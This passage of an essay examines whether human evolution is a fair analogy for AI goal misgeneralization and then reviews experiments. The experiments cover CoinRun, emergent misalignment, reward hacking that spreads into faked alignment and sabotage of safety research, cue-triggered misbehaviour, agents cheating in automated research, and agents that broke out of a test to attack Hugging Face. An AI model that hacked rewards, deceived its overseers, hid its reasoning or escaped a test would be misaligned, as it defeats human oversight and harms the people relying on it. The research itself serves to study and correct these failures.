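Kaj Sotala (2023), in *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target*, rejects the argument's starting point. He illustrates this with a breeder who likes pale moths. Of the breeder's 100 moths, 36 have two genes for light colour, 48 have one and 16 have none. The breeder breeds from all of the first group, three quarters of the second and half of the third, which raises the share of light genes from 60% to 67.5% in the next generation. If every chosen moth passes on 100 genes, each light gene leaves 45 copies on average and each dark gene 32.5.

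These numbers are the fitnesses of the two genes, but the breeder was selecting for pale moths, not fitness, and the numbers only measure how strongly he favoured them. In industrial England, birds did the selecting by eating the pale moths that stood out against soot, then the dark ones once the air was cleaner. Sotala concludes that natural selection favours a changing set of traits, so we should expect it to have produced minds that want the things it favoured rather than fitness itself. One of those things is caring for children, which most people still want to do.

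On this reading, training an AI to care about human values resembles the way evolution selected people to care about their offspring. People still care about their children despite the arrival of cities, writing and contraceptives, so Sotala considers this weak evidence that an AI's values would also last.

A commenter replied that selection always favoured the moths that survived and reproduced better, and only the best colour changed. Similarly, when AI systems train against one another at the board game Go, a tactic that beats weak opponents earns rewards only until the opponents learn to answer it. Sotala answered that a Go program is always rewarded for winning, whereas people evolved a mixture of desires that were more or less directly useful for leaving descendants.

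The two then agreed on a modest claim, that once a process has produced a motive, the reason it did so no longer controls what behaviour the motive leads to. Sotala objects to the stronger claim that the human record gives good reason to expect an AI's behaviour to depart almost beyond recognition from its intended goal. The commenter thought advanced AI would be dangerous even if only the modest claim were true. They disagree about how far behaviour is likely to move and how much harm a given departure would do, and evolutionary biology can't settle either question.

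Sotala also denies that contraceptives broke a link that had held until recently. People have always limited the number of children they raise, including by infanticide, and he thinks evolution gave them several desires and a way of weighing them against each other. He cites the economist Robin Hanson's suggestion that wealth is returning people to the habits of foragers, who had smaller families than farmers. If so, people today weigh their desires in the same way they always have.

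Births in France fell long before modern birth control existed, which supports Sotala's point about contraceptives. But this history doesn't show that people have returned to an old pattern. Prehistoric women who lived through their fertile years probably raised two or three children to adulthood, more than the average woman in a rich country now has. The same way of weighing desires can produce a new result when the choices change, which is all that step 3 requires.

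### Eight billion people

The most direct challenge to step 3 is based on population size. In *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, Jacob Cannell (2023) argues that there are more than 10,000 times as many humans as members of a typical great ape species. He adds that if intelligence usually turned animals away from reproduction, archaeologists should have found the ruins of other intelligent species that stopped breeding and died out. He therefore treats human evolution as a great success for alignment, meaning the match between what a process selects for and what its product does.

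His critics reply that selection favours genes that become more common relative to others, whether or not they make the population larger. One commenter describes a gene that helps its carriers reproduce slightly more than non-carriers, but slightly reduces everyone's reproduction for each copy in the population. If carriers have 10% more offspring than non-carriers, a gene that starts at 1% of the population passes 50% after about 49 generations, even if the population shrinks the whole time. A gene with the opposite effects would disappear, even though it would have made the species more numerous.

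Fitness in this relative sense depends on what individuals do with their opportunities. Yudkowsky and Soares point out in *A lot of people want kids*, from the book's supplement, that people compete far harder for promotions and places at elite universities than for chances to donate sperm or eggs. Sperm banks pay their donors, but men who wanted to maximize their descendants would pay to donate. The Swedish family records are better evidence, because they show that people who had more children also had more later descendants.

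Cannell answers that selection always works by trying many variations, most of which fail, so it makes no difference whether an individual dies young or chooses not to have children. He also mentions men who have gone to great lengths, and in some cases committed crimes, to father children by sperm donation. TekhneMakre, his opponent in the dialogue, thinks such men are too rare to matter. But TekhneMakre does give up the word "misalignment" in its usual sense, because evolution has no goals for anyone to be misaligned with, and replaces it with "selection-misalignment", in which a process selects strongly for one thing and produces a planner that tries to achieve another.

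Cannell's measure, population size, is also too insensitive to detect the problem in dispute. If world fertility fell to 1.5 and stayed there, with a replacement level of 2.1, each generation would be about 71% of the size of the one before. After ten generations, or some 300 years, the present population would have shrunk to 3.5% of its size, or about 280 million people. Humans would still count as a success by Cannell's measure, because they would far outnumber any other species of great ape.

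Past population growth doesn't show that people were trying to increase their numbers. They wanted food, health and power, which happened to support more people. Cannell considers it circular to argue from a predicted decline, since the population has grown so far. That point was fairer in 2023, when a commenter on his post cited a world fertility rate of 2.3 as safely above replacement. World fertility may already have fallen below replacement since then.

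Cannell's argument also depends on there being many AI systems. Individual people vary greatly in how much they want children, but the variation averages out over a population. If power were spread among many AI systems that each cared somewhat about people, their other aims might similarly cancel out. He accepts that the comparison fails if one AI takes over, which would be like a single medieval person gaining magical control of the world. He puts the chance that the world would still do reasonably well by evolution's measure at 50% to 90%, which he says leaves a high risk of disaster.

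### Is caring about children close enough?

Most people do want children, so one might hope that an AI would care about people at least to that extent. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that people care about children rather than genes. They imagine a treatment that makes a child immune to disease by replacing all the DNA in the child's cells with other molecular machinery. They expect most parents would eventually accept it, even though it would end the copying of their DNA. They suggest that an AI that cared about friendliness in this way might invent something that satisfied its version of friendliness but was worthless to people.

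*The Evolution Argument Sucks* (2026), an online essay, disputes the biology. The word "gene" can mean a stretch of DNA or a unit of inheritance, and selection acts on genes in the second sense. An organism could easily pack several extra copies of its DNA into every cell without raising its fitness, which depends on passing on traits. If the treated children still inherited their parents' traits and passed them on, they would continue the lineage in every respect relevant to selection.

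The objection defeats the example but not the distinction between concern for children and fitness. Couples who adopt, or who use both donor eggs and donor sperm, raise children who inherit neither partner's traits, and many love them as much as other parents love theirs. Concern for children and fitness therefore already diverge in some families, without any imaginary technology. Such cases are fairly rare, so they can't show that the two will usually diverge.

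### Genomes and trained networks

Quintin Pope objects that the argument compares the wrong processes. Natural selection changes genomes, which only set up a brain's structure, inborn rewards and ways of learning. The brain then learns most of what it knows within one lifetime. As Pope explains in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, AI developers train one large model and keep what it has learned, rather than training millions of separate learners, deleting them and keeping only a slightly better recipe for the next batch.

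Pope thinks this explains why human abilities grew so suddenly. In *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?*, another copy of his argument, he writes that learning within lifetimes involved billions of times more optimization than evolution's search over genomes, but nearly all of it was lost when each person died. Once people could pass on what they had learned, knowledge accumulated very quickly. AI training already keeps its results, so developers can't get a similar jump by starting to preserve them.

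That is a strong objection to using human history as evidence for a sudden jump in AI abilities, but its effect on the claim about proxies is less clear. In *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, Yudkowsky and Soares accept the difference but think it makes matters worse. The human genome has about 3 billion DNA bases, which can hold 750 megabytes at two bits each. That was too little for selection to encode a complete guide to when lying was safe, and it was simpler to build people who really cared about honesty and friendship. A model with 405 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 810 gigabytes, over 1,000 times as much as the genome. Gradient descent can encode huge numbers of separate patterns, so it depends less on such simple solutions.

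The same numbers can support the opposite conclusion. *The Evolution Argument Sucks* points out that selection would have had great difficulty encoding a concept as abstract as genetic fitness in a genome so that every adult would pursue it, however they grew up. Evolution's failure to do this is weak evidence about whether developers can give a network a goal by training the network itself. A network's greater capacity lets training reach the intended goal more directly, but it also lets training reach more proxies that score just as well. Which effect is larger depends on the training data and methods, and genome size doesn't help predict it.

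One of the essay's commenters prefers to compare AI training with learning in a single lifetime. The brain's inborn rewards then correspond to the training score, and the values a person acquires to the system's learned goals. For example, someone whose brain rewards praise may come to care about medicine for its own sake. This comparison matches the mechanics of training better, but it makes low fertility nearly irrelevant, because the person's values depart from the brain's rewards rather than from fitness.

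### Direct evidence and the general claim

*The Evolution Argument Sucks* also makes an objection that does not depend on any of these mismatches. It argues that evolution may have been among the best available guides to how AI would behave in 2005, but researchers can now train systems, put them in unfamiliar situations and see what they do. The essay compares this to estimating war casualties. Most wars have killed or wounded fewer than a million people, which is a reasonable starting point for guessing the casualties of a future war, but it would be absurd to rely on it for a present war for which direct figures exist, even poor ones.

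Mechanize's *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* criticizes Yudkowsky and Soares more harshly, arguing that they rest their case on an analogy with evolution and offer no theory that data could refute. Mechanize is an AI company with a commercial interest in the debate's outcome, but its complaint is reasonable when applied to the strong form of the argument. If a well-behaved system is treated as one whose proxies have not yet failed, and a badly behaved system as confirmation, no result could count against the theory.

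Defenders can reply that they never needed evolution as a premise. Another commenter on *The Evolution Argument Sucks* argues more generally that when a process adjusts a complicated system until it scores well, the score does not show how the system achieves it, so nobody can safely infer how the system will behave in conditions unlike its training. Evolution is one example among others. Yudkowsky and Soares similarly write that they expect complications from any method of growing a superintelligence, including methods with no parallel in biology.

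The general claim is much harder to dispute, but it is weaker. It supports uncertainty about how AI systems will behave in new conditions, which is a good reason to test them. It doesn't imply that unintended goals are likely, let alone that they would be catastrophic. Those conclusions need evidence about particular systems, or an argument that most goals that score well in training would be bad.

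A character in *The Standard Analogy*, a fictional dialogue, says he often brings up human evolution because it is the only known case of an optimization process producing a mind with general intelligence. But it is a single case, even though fertility has declined in more than 200 countries. People in those countries all inherited much the same mind, so the countries can't count as 200 separate tests of what selection produces.

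Training a model for a task may be more like breeding animals for a trait than like natural selection, as *Selective breeding as an alternate analogy for gradient descent* proposes. Breeders choose what they want, look at the results and change their methods. The philosopher Will MacAskill makes the related point that evolution was not trying to produce creatures that would maximize fitness in unfamiliar environments. Max Harms agrees in *Max Harms's Shortform*, and accepts that the comparison with evolution has limited value. Developers can deliberately include unfamiliar situations in training, but like breeders, they can select only on what they observe. A breeder who keeps the dogs that behave well in his presence may get dogs that misbehave when he is away.

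### How the analogy depends on why fertility fell

Writers on AI usually mention contraception as if it were the accepted cause of low fertility. The competing theories of fertility decline correspond to different AI failures, or to none, and a developer would need different precautions against each failure.

| Why families became small | Closest AI counterpart | Support from the fertility evidence |
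|---|---|---|
| Contraceptives separated sex from births | A learned proxy stops producing the intended result when a new option appears | Good for unplanned births after 1960, poor for the start of the decline |
| People compete for status among strangers | A system overreacts to an exaggerated version of a familiar cue | Plausible but mostly untested |
| People copy admired people with few children | A system's goals change through later learning | Some support from Polish villages and Brazilian television, with other explanations possible |
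| Parents follow an old rule about investing in children | A system keeps a decision rule whose assumptions no longer hold | Fits the Swedish records, but little evidence that the rule evolved |
| Small families leave more descendants in the long run | None, since the behaviour still meets the criterion | The Swedish records contradict it |

Contraception is the simplest case. Suppose developers train a help-desk system to close customers' complaints, and during training it can close one only by solving the problem. After release, it gets access to a button that closes complaints directly. Its goal and abilities are unchanged, but pressing the button satisfies the goal without helping anyone. Developers could guard against this by checking, before they give the system a new tool, whether the tool creates new ways to satisfy the system's apparent goal.

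Fertility is a poor example of a failed proxy, because couples who relied on withdrawal to avoid pregnancy were already putting another wish ahead of immediate desire. The nearest AI counterpart is a system with several goals, one of which takes priority more often when circumstances change. Testing each goal separately would miss this, so developers would have to study how the system chooses between them. The taste for sugar is a clearer example of a failed proxy, because sucralose satisfies it with almost no calories, and explaining this doesn't require a theory of family size.

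If status is the main cause, the failure resembles the beetle's attraction to the bottle. An AI system that learned to seek signs of approval from a few careful raters may later encounter millions of users, some of whom reward flattery with extravagant praise. It could then respond most strongly to the people it is helping least. Yudkowsky and Soares think something close to this has happened with flattery in AI systems. Testing for this kind of failure would require unusually strong cues as well as unusual situations.

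But some of the evidence on status suggests a different problem, in which striving may still benefit each man who succeeds at it, even as competition lowers births overall. The AI counterpart would be several systems that each do what their owners want but together produce a result none of them wanted, as when trading programs start a market crash. Correcting one system's goals would not help, and might only cause its owner to lose to the others. People would have to change the terms of the competition.

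Copying is the hardest problem for tests before release. One person replying to CuriousApe11's question *Natural selection vs gradient descent* compares biological evolution to changes to a network's basic settings, cultural evolution to changes to how people generate its training data, and individual learning to training on that data. In this comparison, a person's wish for one child may come mainly from the data. An AI that kept learning from users or other AI systems could likewise pick up a goal it didn't have when its developers tested it. Just as a habit of having small families can spread even though people with the habit have fewer children, a bad habit could spread among AI systems if they copied one another faster than developers removed the systems that had it. Developers would need to monitor systems after release and control what they learn from.

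Kaplan's theory of embodied capital suggests a subtler failure. In his account, parents still respond sensibly to the benefits of education, but those benefits no longer lead to more descendants. Similarly, an AI that learned in training that careful checking always helped might keep checking its work in an emergency until it is too late to act. It would be pursuing an ordinary goal, and its behaviour would look conscientious at every step, which could make the error hard to notice.

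If small families maximized long-term fitness, fertility would no longer be an example of step 3. Step 2 would still hold, because a couple who stop at one child for the sake of her schooling are thinking about her future, not gene frequencies, even if the choice eventually leaves them more descendants. People would then have goals that differ from the criterion that shaped them, but still behave as the criterion favours. That would be a mildly reassuring precedent for AI. The family records make it unlikely that small families do maximize long-term fitness, though the records cover few societies and only a few generations.

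## Experiments on AI goals under distribution shift

The most direct evidence on whether trained systems pursue the wrong goal comes from experiments with a distribution shift, a difference between the conditions in which developers train a system and those in which people use it. Many systems simply perform badly after such a shift, but in goal misgeneralization, the system remains competent and pursues a goal its designers did not intend.

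This section uses "goal" as Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) do in *Goal Misgeneralization*, where a system has a goal if its behaviour amounts to performing some task well, whether or not it has anything like a desire. They call a failure goal misgeneralization only if the system could achieve the intended goal in the new conditions, with a little extra training if necessary, and otherwise treat it as a lack of ability.

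### Running past the coin

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave one of the first demonstrations of the failure, using a simple video game called CoinRun. The game's character starts at the left of a level and has to get past monsters and obstacles to reach a coin.

1. They generated 100,000 different levels and always put the coin at the right-hand end, next to a wall.
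2. They trained an agent, a program that chooses moves from the picture on the screen, over 200 million steps of play. It earned 10 points for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else.
3. They then moved the coin to a random place that the agent could reach, without training it further.
4. The agent still dodged monsters and obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

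The score was correct throughout, since only the coin earned points. But in training, getting the coin and going right always led to the same place, so an agent pursuing either goal would have earned the same points. Going right was apparently easier to learn.

Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in *CoinRun* and tested their agent on 50,000 levels. It missed the coin in 41% of them and got it in the other 59%, but many coins lie on the way to the end. A program that only moved and jumped to the right at random got 55.5% of them. The trained agent's small advantage may simply reflect its skill at avoiding monsters and not getting stuck. In one level, the coin was in view behind the agent while it jumped against the right-hand wall.

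When Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable, the agent ran straight through it all 114 times it got there, so even "go to the end" was not quite what it had learned. Yet the part of the program that estimated future points gave its highest values just before the wall. That part and the part that chose the agent's actions had therefore learned different substitutes for the coin, and examining only one would have given a misleading picture of what the agent would do.

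### Why a few moved coins helped

When the coin was randomly placed in 2% of training levels, the agent became much better at seeking it in the test. Suppose an agent that ignores the coin still reaches it in 55% of the levels where it is randomly placed. It then loses points in the other 45% of those levels, or 0.9% of all training levels. A short test could easily miss such a small disadvantage, but training can act on it because it repeats the comparison an enormous number of times.

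The variation has to separate the two goals clearly enough, though. Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent to find cheese in the upper right corner of a maze. The agent kept using location as a guide until they let the cheese appear anywhere in quite a large region around that corner. But in CoinRun, placing the coin anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level was enough to produce an agent that sought the coin wherever it was, according to the recordings on *CoinRun videos*. Developers therefore can't work out in advance how much variation a new task will need.

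Armstrong and colleagues tried a correction that needed no new rewards. Their program compared pictures from the changed levels with its training data and produced two candidate goals, from which a person could pick the right one. After further training on that goal, the agent got the coin in 72% of levels. The method belongs to a company whose staff helped run the test, and CoinRun offers only two obvious goals, while a system trained on a complicated task could have many more.

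Another of Langosco's experiments is closer to the theories of status and embodied capital. An agent earned points for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key made sense. When the researchers reversed the proportions, the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys, although half of them were useless. Yong and colleagues similarly predict that people will pursue status past the point where it helps them have children. However, nobody knows how much status a person needs to have the most descendants, whereas researchers know exactly how many keys are useful in the game.

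### Following a bad guide

In an example from Shah and colleagues, an agent had to visit coloured spheres in an order that changed each time. During training, an expert player visited the spheres in the right order, and the agent learned to follow it. The researchers then replaced the expert with an "anti-expert" that always chose a wrong order. The agent followed it just as skilfully and lost points at each wrong sphere, even though it could observe its losses.

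For comparison, the researchers turned the agent's view upside down. The agent got stuck near the top of the map, a failure of ability that did it little harm. Following the anti-expert did more harm because the agent was good at it. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) makes the same point about systems that plan ahead. If such a system evaluates outcomes wrongly, improving its predictions can lead to worse results, because it plans more competently towards the wrong goal.

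Langosco and colleagues also proposed a formal way to distinguish the two failures. They compare how probable a path would be if the system were pursuing some goal with how probable it would be if the system had only fixed reactions. In a simulated grid, the probability that a path came from a goal-directed system was above 99.9% for a path that led reliably to the goal's old location and about 7% for paths that mostly wandered at random. The calculation quickly becomes impractical for large systems, so claims about the goals of language models rest on less rigorous evidence.

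### Broad misbehaviour after narrow training

Language models face less obvious shifts, such as a new kind of request. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained models to write insecure code without warning the user. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that the models then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations that had nothing to do with code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that training on secure code did not cause it, and neither did training on insecure code that users had requested for teaching. The context of the insecure code therefore seemed to matter as well as the code itself.

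This result differs from CoinRun because the training examples were themselves bad. The surprise was how far the bad behaviour spread. It is also weaker evidence of a goal, because the CoinRun agent consistently ran to the right, while these models gave a variety of harmful answers, and only some of the time. One interpretation, according to Dubiński and colleagues, is that the training changes the general character a model presents to users, in some or all contexts.

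### When cheating on tests spreads

Reward hacking means earning a high score in a way developers did not intend, for instance by making a program pass its tests without fixing the bug. It comes from flawed scoring, so it is not by itself goal misgeneralization. But a system that learns to hack may also behave differently in other settings, and *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that flawed scoring and bad generalization can occur together.

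In late 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reported this kind of spread. Their models learned to hack coding tasks like those Anthropic used in real training. According to the summary in *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026), the models then pretended to share their developers' aims, sabotaged safety research and reasoned about harmful goals. The most reliable remedy was inoculation prompting, in which developers tell the model during training that the hack is acceptable. The model still learns to hack, but because hacking breaks no rule in that context, it is less likely to become a rule-breaker in general.

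Jose and Stastny reproduced both results with a publicly available model. They gave it 103 coding problems with deliberately incorrect tests, so passing required hacking, and hinted at how to hack them. Models that learned to hack became more misaligned on a combined score from ten measures, but models trained with inoculation prompts or on a version of the problems without loopholes did not.

The researchers then tried to change the model's beliefs before it learned to hack, by training it on about 56,000 artificial documents that presented hacking as compatible with good behaviour. The model afterwards spoke favourably of hacking, even when challenged, but these statements poorly predicted the effect of later training. Once it had learned to hack, it was more misaligned than models without this preparation, scoring 0.37 to 0.55 over four runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 over five runs for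 the others.

Other attempts to reproduce the spread have had mixed results. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom of the UK's AI Security Institute studied four open models. The models consistently learned to hack when the prompt described the loopholes, but broader misbehaviour was inconsistent. One version framed a colleague in 65% of trials in an invented office scenario, but misbehaved in only 2.5% of responses to more general questions. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* describes a model that sometimes found new hacks in unfamiliar tasks but did not otherwise become misaligned. Whether hacking spreads into wider misbehaviour therefore depends on the model and the training. The strongest result comes from Anthropic's own systems and training methods, which outsiders can't fully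 examine.

In July 2026, outside any such experiment, OpenAI agents broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that the agents seemed to be acting mainly to find out how the test was scored. This looks like a learned pursuit of scores, but observing finished systems can't establish where the behaviour came from. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, the questions METR wants investigators to answer include whether particular training runs reinforced such behaviour.

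### Corrections that leave something behind

Dubiński and colleagues tested whether common remedies remove emergent misalignment or only hide it. In one experiment, a fifth of the recipes in the training data were for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were harmless. The model gave no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when someone told it they were bored on a fishing trip.

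The table lists remedies for emergent misalignment and for the spread of reward hacking.

| Remedy | Result in ordinary tests | What remained |
|---|---|---|
| Mixing in harmless examples | Under 0.4% misaligned answers from GPT-4o, even with 90% insecure code | 22% when the prompt resembled a coding task, after training on only 20% insecure code |
| Training on harmless conversations afterwards | Models could appear well behaved | Prompts resembling code still brought out misbehaviour after 10,000 harmless examples |
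| Inoculation prompting | Prevented the spread for Jose and Stastny, but had no measurable benefit for Golechha and colleagues | Prompts similar in form to the inoculation could trigger misbehaviour, even if their meaning was the opposite |
| Closing loopholes in training tasks | Prevented the spread for Jose and Stastny | Any loopholes that developers have not found |

These remedies may still be worth using, because they often reduce misbehaviour even when the triggering cue is present. After inoculation, less misbehaviour remained when models trained on their own answers or on examples that included reasoning, which is closer to how companies train them. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), two small models hacked nearly every time while a special instruction was in their training prompts, and almost never once the researchers removed it. But removing one instruction tests only one change of conditions.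 As the fish recipes show, a model that passes ordinary tests may need further tests with prompts that resemble its worst training examples.

### Corrections that carried over

Some corrections to AI behavior also work outside the tests used to develop them. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents devise training methods against ten known failures, including deception, flattery and reward hacking. For up to 48 hours, the agents repeatedly proposed a method, trained a small model with it for about half an hour and checked the scores.

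For each test, the researchers measured how much of the gap to a perfect score a method closed:

(new score − original score) / (1 − original score).

A rise from 0.6 to 0.8 closes half the gap. The researchers then combined three to five tests of the same failure with a geometric mean, which multiplies the *n* results and takes the *n*th root. A method that closes 90% of the gap on two tests and none on a third has an ordinary average of 60% but a geometric mean of zero, so the agents had to improve results on every test. Methods they developed on only one test did not generalize, similar to what happened when the coin was always in the same place.

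The leading method for each of the ten failures also improved results on a test that the agents had never seen. Selected methods worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large and nearly always reduced the failure in longer simulated conversations. This is good evidence that retraining can correct a known failure rather than merely teach a model to pass particular tests.

The study also compared these methods with ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers, and the agents' best methods scored higher. The comparison favored the agents, because the humans could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' score was the best of about 150 attempts. The agents also cheated in 2.4% of 1,601 runs, for instance by resubmitting the same method to get a higher score by chance or by concealing that they had used test data. Developers who use AI systems to correct other systems therefore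 have to check the correcting systems for reward hacking too.

### What developers can do that evolution cannot

The CoinRun researchers knew exactly what the agent was rewarded for, changed only the coin's position and could repeat the training as often as they liked. Nobody can do this with human fertility, because contraceptives, cities and long schooling often arrived together, and researchers can't raise an ancestral population again with one of them missing.

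Retraining is also much faster than selection. Each of Langosco's training runs took about 30 hours on one graphics processor, whereas selection took about 120 years to return fertility to replacement level in the earlier worked example.

Developers can inspect an AI system in ways that have no counterpart in natural selection, but they need to interpret the results carefully. Models made misleading statements about hacking in Jose and Stastny's experiment, and Golechha and colleagues found that a model's written reasoning can mislead too. When they penalized models for drifting too far from their original behaviour, some learned to hack while writing as if they were solving the problem honestly.

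Developers can test only the conditions they think of. *Avalon-M1* (2026), a report on training groups of agents, describes an audit of the training tasks before training began. The developers still merged 305 fixes during training, as increasingly capable agents tried to maximize their scores. For *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), developers had another agent search the training tasks for exploits and kept closing them until it could find no more, though a more capable agent might find others.

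*Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues, 2026) shows why training may leave such gaps. The researchers built language models containing several patterns of behaviour, each of which could vary with the kind of task. Further training favoured whichever pattern scored best on the training tasks, regardless of what it did on others. In this way they produced failures on tasks outside the training set and failures that depended on the apparent date. Because the researchers put the harmful patterns there themselves, the experiment shows that training can select such patterns but not how often they arise on their own.

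A system can also create new conditions through its own success, as people did when they invented modern contraceptives. In another of Shah's games, an agent earned points by cutting down trees, which grew back more slowly when fewer were left. While the agent was unskilled, getting better at cutting always earned it more points. Once it was skilled, it usually cleared the whole forest and earned almost nothing for a long time before it learned to limit its cutting. When the researchers stopped trees from growing back after the last one was gone, an agent that cleared the forest could never recover. Developers' ability to retrain a system is a strong advantage over evolution only if they notice the failure while they can still repair the damage.

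### Conclusions that need no analogy

The CoinRun and language model results do not depend on the comparison with evolution, and would hold even if small families maximized human fitness. The CoinRun result shows that an agent can score correctly in training without learning the intended goal, and that varying the training can correct this when developers know what to vary. The language model experiments show that narrow training can change behaviour widely, and that a model can pass ordinary tests but still misbehave when given a particular cue.

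None of these experiments shows how often AI systems in general develop unintended goals. Researchers often chose conditions in which the failure was likely, so the 41% of missed coins can't be used to predict failure rates in other systems, nor the 8.7% to predict them in every model trained on some bad examples. The successful corrections don't give a general rate either, because researchers already had tests for all ten failures. To estimate how often unintended goals arise in practice, developers would have to test ordinarily trained systems in conditions chosen before anyone knew where they would fail.
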